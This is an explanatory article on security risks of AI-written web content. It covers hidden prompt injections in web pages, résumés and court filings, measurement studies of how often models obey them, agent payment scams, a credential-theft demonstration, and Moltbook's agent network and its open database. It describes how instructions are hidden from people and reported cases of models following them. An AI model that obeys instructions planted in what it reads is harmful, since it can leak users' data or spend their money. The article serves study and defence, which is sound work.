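# Security risks from AI-written text published online

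## How published text reaches people and machines

AI-written text is text that a language model produced and someone published with little or no human editing. It spread across the public web after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and now appears in shop listings, news articles, forum posts, software documentation and code. Both people and programs read it. Search assistants quote it in their answers, coding tools consult it, and companies that build language models collect it to train new ones. The security risks come from having both kinds of reader. A page can mislead a person, carry instructions that a program follows, expose a password, or change what a future model learns.

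Much of this would also hold for text that a person typed. The main differences are that a model can fill a whole site very cheaply and that often nobody reads the result before it goes live.

### One page, four readers

Suppose that a small online shop sells an electric kettle. The owner gives a language model the supplier's data sheet, asks for a product page, and publishes what comes back without reading it. The page gives a price of £40 and a capacity of 1.7 litres. It also promises a five-year guarantee, which does not exist. Further down in the HTML, the markup language of web pages, sits a sentence addressed to AI assistants that urges them to rank this kettle above its rivals. The page's style rules hide that sentence from view. (How it got there can wait.)

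When a person opens the page, her browser reads the HTML, applies the style rules and displays the result, so she sees the price, the capacity and the false guarantee, but not the hidden sentence. The guarantee may fool her, but she can also call the shop and ask about it.

Another shopper asks a chatbot with web search which kettle to buy. The chatbot relies on retrieval, which means its software fetches documents when the shopper asks the question and gives them to the model together with the question. Raw HTML is long and full of code, so the software may first convert it to plain text. A text extractor keeps the words between the HTML tags but does not apply the style rules, because it doesn't display the page. The plain text therefore includes the hidden words, such as a white sentence on a white background.

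In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested whether instructions placed in a web page would reach the AI agents he runs at home. He published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions to AI readers, then asked his system about the bins. Four of the six instructions reached the model as ordinary page text.

| Where the instruction sat | Visible in a browser | Reached the model |
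|---|---|---|
| HTML comment (a note for programmers) | No | No |
| Block that the style rules switch off | No | Yes |
| White text on a white background | No | Yes |
| Alternative text of an image | Not normally | No |
| Element one pixel in size | No | Yes |
| Plain note addressed to AI assistants | Yes | Yes |

The comment and the image text are missing only because the extractor discarded them. A tool that returns the raw HTML would include both, and *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) lists them among the places where attackers put instructions.

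A third shopper asks an AI agent to buy a kettle. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can browse, run code, send mail or pay as well as answer. It may well receive the same extracted text as the search assistant, including the hidden sentence, but it can also act on that text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of threats to generative AI, describes this as a shift from harmful output to harmful action, which may be complete before any human looks. If the hidden sentence skews the agent's choice, the shopper has spent £40 instead of just receiving a bad recommendation. An agent with access to a mailbox or a command line can do a good deal more harm.

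The last reader is a crawler, a program that visits pages and stores copies of them independently of any user's question. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, runs the best-known public archive of such copies and adds a new snapshot of the web about once a month. The methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) describes two of the files the archive keeps for a page, one with the full HTML and another with only the body text. An HTML comment would therefore appear only in the first. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that a snapshot holds 2.74 billion page captures on average, and that the most widely used language models are trained partly on filtered text from the archive.

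The kettle page can enter a training corpus, the collection of text from which a model learns, in this way. No system carries out the hidden sentence at this stage. Training makes the model slightly more likely to produce similar text, as it does with everything else in the corpus. Data poisoning means placing text in a corpus in order to change how the trained model behaves. The owner's careless guarantee does not count because the owner had no such intent, though a model may still learn from it. If the owner corrects the page, the next visitor and the next search assistant will get the corrected version, but the archived copy will keep the error and may be used to train a model that appears much later.

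### No firm line between instructions and data

The search assistant does not simply treat the web page as something to read and the shopper's question as something to act on, because the model receives the question and the page's hidden sentence about the kettle as part of the same sequence of tokens. Tokens are short pieces of text that software represents as numbers, and the model predicts which one is likely to come next. The application assembles the full sequence before each answer. According to Rijo, it contains the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools, the output of any tool the model has called, and the retrieved pages.

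Developers insert markers to show where a user's turn begins or a document ends. These markers are tokens, like the text around them. Training makes a model likely to give them weight but does not guarantee that it will.

Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers learned to remove. In an SQL injection, named after a common database language, an attacker types a command into a web form, say in the field for a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and sends the surname separately, so that the database can never interpret the surname as a command, whatever it contains. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models provide no way to make this separation. He concludes that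 prompt injection may never be eliminated as completely as SQL injection can be. He prefers to regard a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that a less privileged outsider can talk into using its privileges.

Models do not always follow instructions they find in a page. Saxton put his question about the bins to three setups, one of which could run commands, write files and send email. All three answered correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not act on them. He tested only one page on his own system, so the result cannot give a general success rate for attacks. He does not rely on models refusing, and blocks risky tools whenever a model has read a page, because "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control". That seems right, since an attacker can reword a hidden sentence as often as he likes and needs to succeed only once.

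The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" for this weakness in September 2022. Early discussion mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that a model reads as data, hoping the model will obey them. The victim is another user, who may have asked only for a summary. The team demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and test applications they had built on GPT-4. In one case, Bing Chat ran in a browser sidebar and could read the open page, and instructions on that page influenced it even though the user could not see them.

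Greshake and colleagues also sorted the ways of delivering such instructions. An attacker can put them on a public page and wait for a model to retrieve them, email them to an assistant that processes the inbox, or trick a user into pasting them. A short instruction can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The harms they list include data theft, fraud, malware, false summaries and making a service unusable. Their qualitative demonstrations showed that these things could happen on real products, but not how often. A hidden instruction works the same way whether a human or an AI wrote the page that carries it.

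How much damage an injected instruction can do depends on what else the agent has access to. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, whoever controls the untrusted content can make it fetch private data and exfiltrate it, meaning send it somewhere an outsider can read it. Removing any one of the capabilities prevents this kind of theft. However, outside communication is hard to block because any web request can carry data, even a request for an image.

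In 2025, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack that used a web page to steal data through Antigravity, Google's programming environment. According to Willison, the page looked like a technical guide but contained instructions in one-pixel type. Google's model Gemini read the page while working for a programmer, collected credentials and code from the programmer's files, and used a browser tool to send them to a malicious site.

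The trifecta is a rule about data theft, so it does not cover other harms. For example, an agent with a payment card but no access to private files can still buy the wrong product.

### Who meant the harm

The kettle page has two defects, the hidden sentence and the invented guarantee, and there is more than one story about how each arose.

The owner may have asked the model for the hidden sentence. In that case the owner is the attacker, and the model made the harmful text faster and cheaper to write. Alternatively, the owner may have known nothing about it. The supplier's data sheet could have contained an instruction to any AI system that processed it, which the model followed while drafting the page. In that case someone else induced the model to write the harmful text, and the owner is a victim who unknowingly publishes an attack on other people's assistants under his own name.

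An attacker probably isn't needed to explain the guarantee. Product pages tend to mention guarantees, so a model can produce one even when the data sheet has none. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that search chatbots had already made factual mistakes, and had cited each other's mistakes, without any adversarial prompting.

People often confuse these situations because the published page can look identical in all of them. A five-year guarantee, for example, could also be fraud by the owner. The remedies differ. A dishonest owner requires rules and someone to enforce them, an induced model requires control over what it reads before it writes, and a mistake requires fact-checking before publication. Zhang and colleagues instead divide the field into content used as a weapon, attacks on models, and risks from agents that act. Their division helps in choosing technical defences but does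 not distinguish mistakes from attacks.

### How much of the web is AI-written

The best estimate is that about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by the first half of 2025. It comes from *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* by Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), who drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive covering August 2022 to May 2025. They took the oldest stored copy of each page, kept the longest paragraph if it was in English and had at least 100 words, and ran it through Pangram v3, a commercial detector that uses patterns of wording to identify AI-written text. The AI-assisted category includes human writing that a model revised, so the 35% covers more than text written by AI.

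In the team's own tests, Pangram v3 made no errors on texts of more than 50 words. But the tests used only 20 machine texts and 20 human ones in each length band, and a detector that errs one time in ten would still get 20 out of 20 right in about one trial in eight. Visokay and colleagues provide better evidence on false alarms. They ran a later version, Pangram 4, on 20,100 pages archived before 2022, when the web held almost no AI-written text, and it flagged two of them as AI-written.

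Other estimates are broadly similar, with caveats. Pew Research Center also found a share of 35%, for pages in a July 2026 snapshot that were published after ChatGPT's release. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, the figure covers more than three years of publishing, and the detector again came from Pangram. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) puts the share at about 50% and finds it flat since early 2025. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language articles and listicles, a narrower category than all new pages.

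The share of everything now online, old pages included, is naturally lower. Visokay and colleagues scored 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They correct for the detector's errors, and the core of the correction is simple. If *p* is the true share of AI pages, *s* the fraction of them that the detector catches and *f* the fraction of human pages that it flags wrongly, then

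share flagged = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*, and so *p* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For their main detector, an open model from Pangram, *s* is about 0.72 on English text and *f* is 4.5% on English-only pages. If it flagged 20% of such pages, the true share would be about 23%. The full model combines two detectors and estimates error rates separately for different kinds of page. This is necessary because the open model wrongly flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022. Outside English it catches only about 36% of AI text, so the figures for other languages are much less reliable.

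The corrected estimate for English-only pages is 32.8%, but Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found 10% on English-language pages a month earlier in the Pew study, using the same open detector and archive. Missed detections cannot explain the gap, since correcting for them raises the 10% only to about 14%. The Pew team set its own threshold for a positive result and scored the whole body text of each page, while the other team removed menus and excluded pages with little text. These choices probably account for some of the gap, but how much is unknown. The 24% estimate is more carefully corrected than Pew's, but it is not yet settled.

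Both studies find that AI-written pages are far more common on .com addresses than on .gov or .edu ones. Visokay and colleagues also find a rate of 27.5% among the least-linked sites, against 11.6% among the most central. The least-linked group consists of small businesses (such as a kettle shop), local organisations and personal pages.

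## Hidden instructions on web pages and in documents

Sentences like the hidden one on the kettle page exist on the real web, but they are rare and most don't promote a product. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for text that gives orders to AI systems and found it on 9,676 pages.

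### Counting injections on the web

The team searched for phrases because having a language model judge a billion pages would cost too much. They collected wording from earlier research and published attacks, much of it telling a model to disregard its previous instructions, and swapped in synonyms, which brought the list to 3,963 phrases. A string-matching algorithm called Aho–Corasick looks for all of them in one pass through a page, so the search time grows in proportion to the page's length.

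A match alone proves little, since tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches, grouping near-identical ones, and kept those that gave instructions to a machine. They kept 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. They accepted any match in an HTTP header without further review. Headers are lines that a server sends before a page for software to read, and browsers don't display them. Accepting these matches seems safe enough, because people are very unlikely to put tutorials in headers.

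The team also searched Censys and Shodan, which scan internet addresses and so find servers that no page links to. These searches added 3,312 injections, bringing the total to 15,387 on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts (a host is roughly one website). Because the team searched these two services only for pages with injections, only the Common Crawl figures measure how common injections are.

In Common Crawl, 80.6% of the injections were in the site operator's own content. Another 17.6% were in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job adverts, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. Injections that strangers plant through comment sections are therefore unusual, at least in this sample. Operators did not necessarily know about the injections in their own content. If the kettle shop's model had copied an instruction from the supplier's data sheet, for example, that injection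 would also count as the operator's own content.

The team then grouped the injections by apparent aim. One injection can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts | What the text typically asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Random numbers, endless repetition, occasionally a command that deletes data |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | No training on the content, no reuse of personal details |
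| Bot detection | 3,096 | 245 | A telltale phrase in the reply, or a visit to a particular address |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Some unrelated new task |
| Reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise, citations, links or a high rating |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | The developer's instructions, or secret keys |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but most sites combine the two. Of 2,042 hosts, 1,864 have disruption injections and 1,795 have data protection injections, so at least 1,617 must have both. Typical owners seem to want to keep scrapers (programs that copy a site's content) away and to spoil whatever they take. Owners can already list what automated visitors may fetch in a file called robots.txt, but AI agents do not consistently follow it. An injection can't target scrapers alone, so it may also spoil the summary when an assistant fetches the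 page for one of the site's own readers.

Product and content promotion, as in the kettle shop example, accounts for 1,040 injections, or about 7%. Almost all of the 542 attempts to force a citation come from a single website.

Very few people seem to write their own injections. 54 templates cover 95% of the cases, and the most common is an instruction to return random numbers. Another template, an instruction to repeat a fixed string forever, appears on 1,018 hosts, nearly always once per host. Almost exactly as many hosts use a header called X-LLM, and these are probably the same hosts. One operator or one piece of software may be responsible for all of them, which would be half of the 2,042 hosts.

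About 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor. Roughly half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, which a text extractor normally doesn't pass on to a chatbot. Others were in programmers' comments or in structured data, a machine-readable summary of the page that site owners supply to search engines. The team checked the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements by loading the pages in a browser in January 2026. They judged 2,703 hidden and 236 visible, and most of the rest had disappeared.

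The figure for hidden text may be somewhat too high. The team counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual accessibility minimum for normal text, but pale grey text can be legible below that ratio. They also counted text outside the visible part of the window, which may include text that a visitor would reach by scrolling. Neither point affects the injections in headers, comments and structured data, which make up 70% of the total.

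The injections also tend to be old. The team looked up earlier copies of the 9,676 pages in the Internet Archive. Of the copies they found, 93% of those from three months before the October snapshot already had an injection, as did 77% from six months before and 66% from a year before. These figures cover only injections that survived until October, so they don't show how long injections usually last. About a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone by January, partly because job adverts had expired and forms had changed.

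### How often models obey

To test whether the injections work, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different ones at random, each with a real page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read each answer to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction instead of summarising the page.

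| Form in which the model received the page | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, headers included | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models (up to 8 billion parameters) followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups.

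The researchers attribute this to clues in the HTML. A model that sees the style rule hiding a sentence, or sees that the sentence is inside a comment, has some reason to distrust it. Plain text removes these clues, so the hidden instruction looks like any other sentence on the page. This makes plain text the riskier format, although it is convenient for developers.

HTML seems safer than it is because many of those runs failed. The pages were too long for the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, and a model that produces no summary can't follow an injection. Leaving out the failed runs raises compliance from 1.1% to about 1.4% on HTML and from 0.2% to about 0.3% on raw responses. The failures therefore explain only a little of the gap, unless the longest pages would have been unusually effective attacks. The snapshot results support this, since those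 runs rarely failed and compliance was still low.

The 3.9% rate could also be too low. Text extraction drops headers and comments, so if some of the 100 injections came from there, the plain-text runs never contained them. The rate among models that received the instruction would then be higher.

The two closed models in the test, one of them OpenAI's GPT-5.4, pointed out the injected text in about a quarter of their runs, and small models did so in about 5%. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still obeyed it, for instance by warning the user about the page and then switching to German.

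These trials covered only summaries. The models had no tools, so the worst they could do was give a bad answer, and the trials can't show whether an agent would have run a command or spent money.

### Why the average page is the wrong measure

The 9,676 pages in 1.2 billion amount to about 8 per million. At the 3.9% compliance rate, a tool reading random pages as plain text would follow an injected instruction about once in three million pages, usually to produce some nonsense. This estimate is crude because the trials used each wording once, while the web repeats a few wordings thousands of times, and because the page count is a minimum. But even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the risk per random page is small.

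Agents read the pages that a search engine returns for a particular query, and an attacker can choose which query to target. If an attacker gets a page with hidden instructions to the top of the results for the name of a software library, nearly every agent looking for that library will read it, even if such pages are rare on the web as a whole.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), from the security company Zscaler, describes two such campaigns. The first used a website that posed as documentation for a Python library. The attacker had filled its HTML with search terms about installing the package and fixing errors, which pushed it up the search rankings. A programmer's agent looking for help would find a claim, in the structured data and in text positioned far off the screen, that the error came from a missing licence and that a $3 developer key would fix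 it. The site offered payment by card link or cryptocurrency transfer, and after a crypto payment it generated a fake key so that the purchase would appear to have worked.

The $3 price is clever because it looks like a normal cost of completing a task, and many spending limits would allow it. The attacker also published ten code repositories linking to similar sites where, according to SC Media, the attacker requested small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so this was an ordinary scam that also targeted AI agents.

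Zscaler tested 26 models in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, using an agent with web browsing, a payment tool and no spending limit. Four models made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. None of the four is its maker's newest model. Four in 26 is still far more than one in three million, and the harm would be lost money rather than a spoiled summary.

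The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The page contained hidden text, aimed at AI readers, claiming that the fake address was the verified official one and should rank first. Here the results depended on which other pages the model was given. When Zscaler supplied the real DeBank site, no model accepted the fake. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared among other web sources without the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it was the only page supplied. The other 24 models got it right.

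Zscaler doesn't report any runs without the hidden text, so it isn't clear how much of this was due to the injection and how much to a convincing fake page. There is no confirmed victim. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam payment, and Zscaler thinks the money may have come from earlier attacks.

### What the other scans found

Google ran a similar search on several Common Crawl snapshots and published the results in *AI threats in the wild* (2026). Its team searched for known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each match was out of place in its document, and checked what remained by hand. They found pranks, polite requests to add context to a summary, search-engine promotion, and attempts to keep AI agents out. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. The team also found a few attempts at data theft and file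 deletion. Most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners, and the team saw little use of the advanced techniques that researchers had already published.

The widely repeated figure is a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts. An increase from 25 pages to 33 would be 32%, as would one from 2,500 to 3,300, and the smaller increase could easily be chance. Even with counts, two measurements three months apart would be weak evidence of a trend.

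Security companies take a darker view. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reports that attackers are already using the method in earnest. Its main example is a scam advert for "military" glasses, with a fake discount and invented comments. The page contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to make an AI ad checker approve the advert. Some were in several languages, some used lookalike letters from other alphabets, and others appeared only after a script had run. The attacker had also labelled the layers in the code. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a working ad checker.

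Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (2026) describes ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint found. One contained step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, which Sewani treats as ready for use in an attack. He also takes the identical wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling. However, the wording would also match if people were copying a joke from each other, and a code comment on one of the ten pages labels the text "AI funnies". Sewani suggests that this label is camouflage, but it could equally be true. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), which covers both reports, notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

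These reports can't simply be added together because their cases overlap. Unit 42's list also includes the PayPal page and one of the sites in Zscaler's first campaign. The proportions also differ. Unit 42 puts visible text at 37.8% of delivery methods, while Khodayari and colleagues found only 236 plainly visible injections among 15,387. Attempts to destroy data make up 14.2% of Unit 42's cases, while command-style injections make up about 1% in the academic study. Different definitions explain some of this, but the samples differ as well. Unit 42 used its own telemetry (data sent back by security systems), which may contain more crime than a general crawl does. The security firms also sell protection against these attacks, so it makes sense to rely on the pages they document and be more cautious about how they characterize the threat.

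None of the scans measured how often injections have succeeded against real users, because they examined web pages and not the agents that visited them. A site can also show its injection only to AI agents and serve a clean page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. Khodayari and colleagues add that their search would miss instructions in images, in languages other than English, or in unfamiliar wording. Common Crawl's archive doesn't include most social media, so the counts leave out injections on networks such as Moltbook, where AI agents write the posts. They also leave out the instructions that some "Summarize with AI" buttons pass directly to a chatbot.

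For this subject, the largest gap in the evidence is that nobody knows which of these texts a machine wrote. Detectors of AI writing need longer passages (Dolezal and colleagues scored only paragraphs of at least 100 words), and the most common injections are one sentence long. The best hint is a single example from Google, an intricate promotional instruction that its team thought an automated search-optimisation suite had generated and inserted into the site's text.

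Machine-written injections may be more common than the scans suggest, because the scans search for known phrases and would miss instructions that a language model had reworded, which models do very well. For the injections that the scans do find, machine authorship hardly matters, because copying a stock sentence takes almost no effort. A model would save more work on the rest of the scam, such as the fake documentation and the repositories that lead to it, though Zscaler does not say how the attacker produced them.

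### Résumés and court filings

Hidden instructions are far more common in résumés than on the web, because applicants send their résumés straight to a reader, have good reason to expect software to screen them, and have a lot to gain from a high score. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes a study of 196,682 real résumés from a hiring platform, at least 1% of which contained hidden instructions to the AI system. The study used two sets of résumés, one from 17 months of recent applications and the other from six and a half years of records from several employers' systems, so the researchers could track changes over time. The practice is growing quickly as tutorials, templates and videos spread.

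One in a hundred is more than a thousand times the rate for web pages. The ratio is rough because the two studies used different detection methods, but differences in method could not plausibly explain the whole gap.

The 1% figure measures how often applicants attempt an injection, not how often they get the job. It also depends on what counts as an injection. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, define it as subtle self-promotion that adds no new qualifications but is designed to influence a model's evaluation. This definition doesn't require the text to be hidden, and a fair number of honest résumés might meet it. Concealment seems the better criterion, because an employer can discount boasting she sees but not text that only her software receives.

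Employers also hide instructions in job adverts. In the web study, some adverts contained instructions for AI agents that apply on a person's behalf, for example to begin the application by admitting to being a bot. Hiring can now involve hidden messages from employers to applicants' agents, as well as messages that applicants hide in résumés for employers' screening tools.

Hidden instructions have also appeared in a court filing. On 24 July 2026, a plaintiff representing himself in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a Connecticut Superior Court case, filed a motion that contained tiny white text on a white background. According to the court's description, quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, the text was an instruction for any AI model reviewing the document to agree with the filing and work towards reversing the clerk's earlier refusal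 of his request.

The hidden text could not have worked, because the court does not use AI to process documents. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone working at the court spotted the text, and that the plaintiff's later filings contained more hidden messages, including a link to a SpongeBob clip. The court took away his electronic filing privileges, according to Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight*.

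Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* reports that Judge Walter Spader compared the hidden text to an improper ex parte communication, which means contacting the court without the other side's knowledge. The comparison is apt because the offence is addressing one reader without the others' knowledge, regardless of whether a model read the text or a chatbot wrote it.

The case was easy because someone noticed. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, a judge's thought exercise, Schlegel worries about the filings where nobody does. A PDF can hide text in much the same ways as a web page, so the judge could read one document while her software processes another. A clerk can check by searching the file's text, or copying it out, and comparing it with the visible page, but that takes time and someone has to think of it.

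### Traps for AI readers

An author can also hide a request for praise in a research paper, in case a reviewer gives the file to a chatbot instead of reading it. Unit 42 mentions review manipulation in academic papers among the low-impact cases that came before its own findings.

An author who gets caught can claim, as the Connecticut plaintiff could not, that the text was a honeypot, a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. The claim could be true, because people do set such traps. Most of the 3,096 bot-detection injections in the web study are instructions to produce a telltale phrase. About 600 are honeypots in a stricter sense, with instructions to do something revealing, such as requesting a particular web address so that the site's log records the visit.

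These traps all rely on a signal that a human would almost never produce by accident, and they offer no other benefit to whoever set them. A hidden request for a favourable review meets neither condition. Human reviewers often write favourable reviews, so the author can't tell from one whether a model wrote it, and the author gains if a model obeys. Someone who only wanted to catch AI reviewers could ask for an odd but harmless phrase and inform the editor beforehand. It would be better still if the journal or conference inserted the request, since it has no stake in the verdict and can act on what it finds.

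Even a fair trap will miss many AI-written reviews. In the summary trials, the closed models followed an injection in 0.6% of runs and pointed one out in 25%, so a reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot may well get a warning about the trap. An instruction written for this purpose might work better than the crude ones found on web pages, but the absence of the planted phrase is still very little evidence that a person wrote the review.

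## Moltbook, a social network written by AI agents

Moltbook is a discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote. It opened in late January 2026 and resembles Reddit, with topic boards called submolts. People may read it but are not supposed to post. Its intended readers are AI agents, so attackers do not need to hide malicious instructions as they do on ordinary web pages.

### How agents took part

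The site's founder, Matt Schlicht, designed it for OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Owners give the assistant new abilities by adding skills, which are bundles of written instructions, sometimes with scripts.

*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) described how agents joined the site. The owner sent the agent a link to a skill on Moltbook's website. The agent read the skill, saved it on the owner's computer, registered an account and sent back a link, which the owner used to claim the account by posting on X. The skill also instructed the agent to add a regular task of fetching a file from moltbook.com every four hours or so and following the instructions in it. Willison pointed out that this was safe only as long as the site's owner stayed honest and nobody broke into the site.

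At a check-in, the agent could also read other agents' posts, vote and reply. It was supposed to follow the file's instructions and only discuss the posts, but nothing in the model enforced this distinction. Any reply it wrote was public and became input for the next agent that read the thread, so text could copy itself from agent to agent.

The possible damage depended on what the owner had connected to the agent. Willison noted that people were giving these assistants access to their private email and data, and he quoted an agent whose owner had given it remote control of an Android phone. Joining Moltbook gave an agent two of the three capabilities in his lethal trifecta, since it read strangers' posts and could publish its own, and a connected mailbox added the third, access to private data.

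Zenity Labs, a security research group, tested whether agents acted on what they read by publishing posts on several submolts with links to a website it controlled. According to The Decoder, more than 1,000 separate agent endpoints (roughly, machines running an agent) from over 70 countries visited the website within a week. The website only recorded the visits. The result shows that a stranger's post could make software on about a thousand machines contact an address the stranger had chosen. It doesn't show that the same agents would have run a command or handed over a password, which are riskier actions than opening a link.

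### The open database

On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a hosted database service. A site that uses Supabase can safely publish its access key in the code it sends to browsers if the database has rules about which rows each visitor may read or change. As Wiz explains in *Hacking Moltbook*, the site had no such rules, so anyone with the published key had full access to the database.

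Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code, so the AI-written text that caused the problem here was the code itself. Human programmers also forget this kind of setting, but Wiz has repeatedly found exposed keys in applications built with AI.

The database held about 1.5 million API tokens, strings that let software log in as a particular agent. It also held about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained OpenAI keys in plain text, so Moltbook's mistake also exposed accounts at an unrelated company.

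Moltbook's team closed the most sensitive tables to outside readers within hours of Wiz's first message. Wiz then found it could still edit posts, and confirmed this by changing a live one. The team blocked editing 13 minutes after Wiz discovered the problem. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports that the site also reset every agent's key. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the flaw independently, so it's quite possible that an attacker had found it too.

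Wiz considers the ability to edit posts far more dangerous than the leak. This seems right, because a Moltbook token gives access only to a Moltbook account. A thief could use it to post as a well-known agent, but not to read the owner's mail. To reach the mail, the thief would have to get the agent to cooperate by giving it text to read. With write access, the thief could insert an instruction into a post that thousands of agents were already reading, and the post would keep its author's name, votes and ranking.

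A thief with stolen tokens can do some of this by publishing new posts under another agent's name. However, a new post starts with no votes, and resetting the tokens ends the impersonation. Resetting them does not undo anything an agent did after reading an altered post.

The file that agents fetched at each check-in would have been an even better target, because agents were supposed to obey it. Wiz reports access only to the database.

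### What the attack counts measure

The most detailed study of attacks on the site is *Agents in the Wild* by Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026). They searched for patterns typical of attacks in a public archive covering 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from 28 January to 5 February. They found 15,915 instances, of which 61.5% were "API injection", 31.9% social engineering and 3.7% prompt injection.

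Social engineering means manipulating readers through persuasion. One example was an essay about liberation that encouraged agents to question and break their safety guidelines. The other labels are less clear. The team gives no example of API injection, its largest category. Its example of prompt injection is a post that describes a flaw in the site's voting system and gives code for exploiting it, which isn't an injection in the usual sense.

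Zhang and colleagues conclude that the most effective attacks are social rather than technical. Their data show that persuasive posts were common and that some had very high scores, but they do not show that agents acted on these posts. Among responses to attack posts, 17.0% treated the content as philosophy, 7.5% warned against it or reported it, and 4.9% went along with it. Even an agent that replies in agreement may not change its behaviour. The Decoder reports that narrative posts worked in Zenity's research and crude injections did not, which gives some support to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion.

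They also report that attack posts received six times the engagement of normal posts. This compares mean scores, 309.3 against 51.3, and one or two posts may account for most of the gap. Other averages in the study put the mean score of all posts at about 61.9. If *a* is the share of posts that the detector flagged as attacks, then

309.3 × *a* + 51.3 × (1 − *a*) = 61.9, and so *a* ≈ 0.041.

This makes about 5,600 attack posts with a total of 1.74 million points. The site's four highest-scoring posts, which the team describes as social engineering, together have 2.77 million points, so the detector can't have flagged more than two of them. The remaining attack posts averaged 50 to 77 points if it flagged two of the four, or roughly 180 to 205 if it flagged one.

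The scores are also unreliable. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, or about 27 for every agent in the archive. The voting flaw may have let one agent vote many times by sending requests simultaneously, and outsiders could edit the database for part of the period.

Comments are probably a better measure, and attack posts received 2.1 times as many on average (8.0 against 3.8). This comparison also needs caution, because the ten most active accounts wrote nearly half of all comments. Three of those accounts also wrote three of the four top posts.

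For *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) collected 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days and had a language model classify each as benign, toxic, manipulative or malicious. Toxic posts contained harassment or insults, and manipulative ones used pressure, such as false authority or invented urgency. The malicious category covered scams, credential theft, harmful commands and prompt injection.

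*Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) reported an earlier count of 506 prompt injections in 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the first 72 hours. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* gives a much higher estimate, classifying about one item in ten as an injection attempt.

| Count | What it includes | Number found | Share of items |
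|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, attack detector | Prompt injection | About 590 | 0.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, separate scan | "Agent manipulation", including stock injection phrases | 5,105 | 1.1% |
| 10a Labs | Malicious posts | 3,378 | 1.5% |
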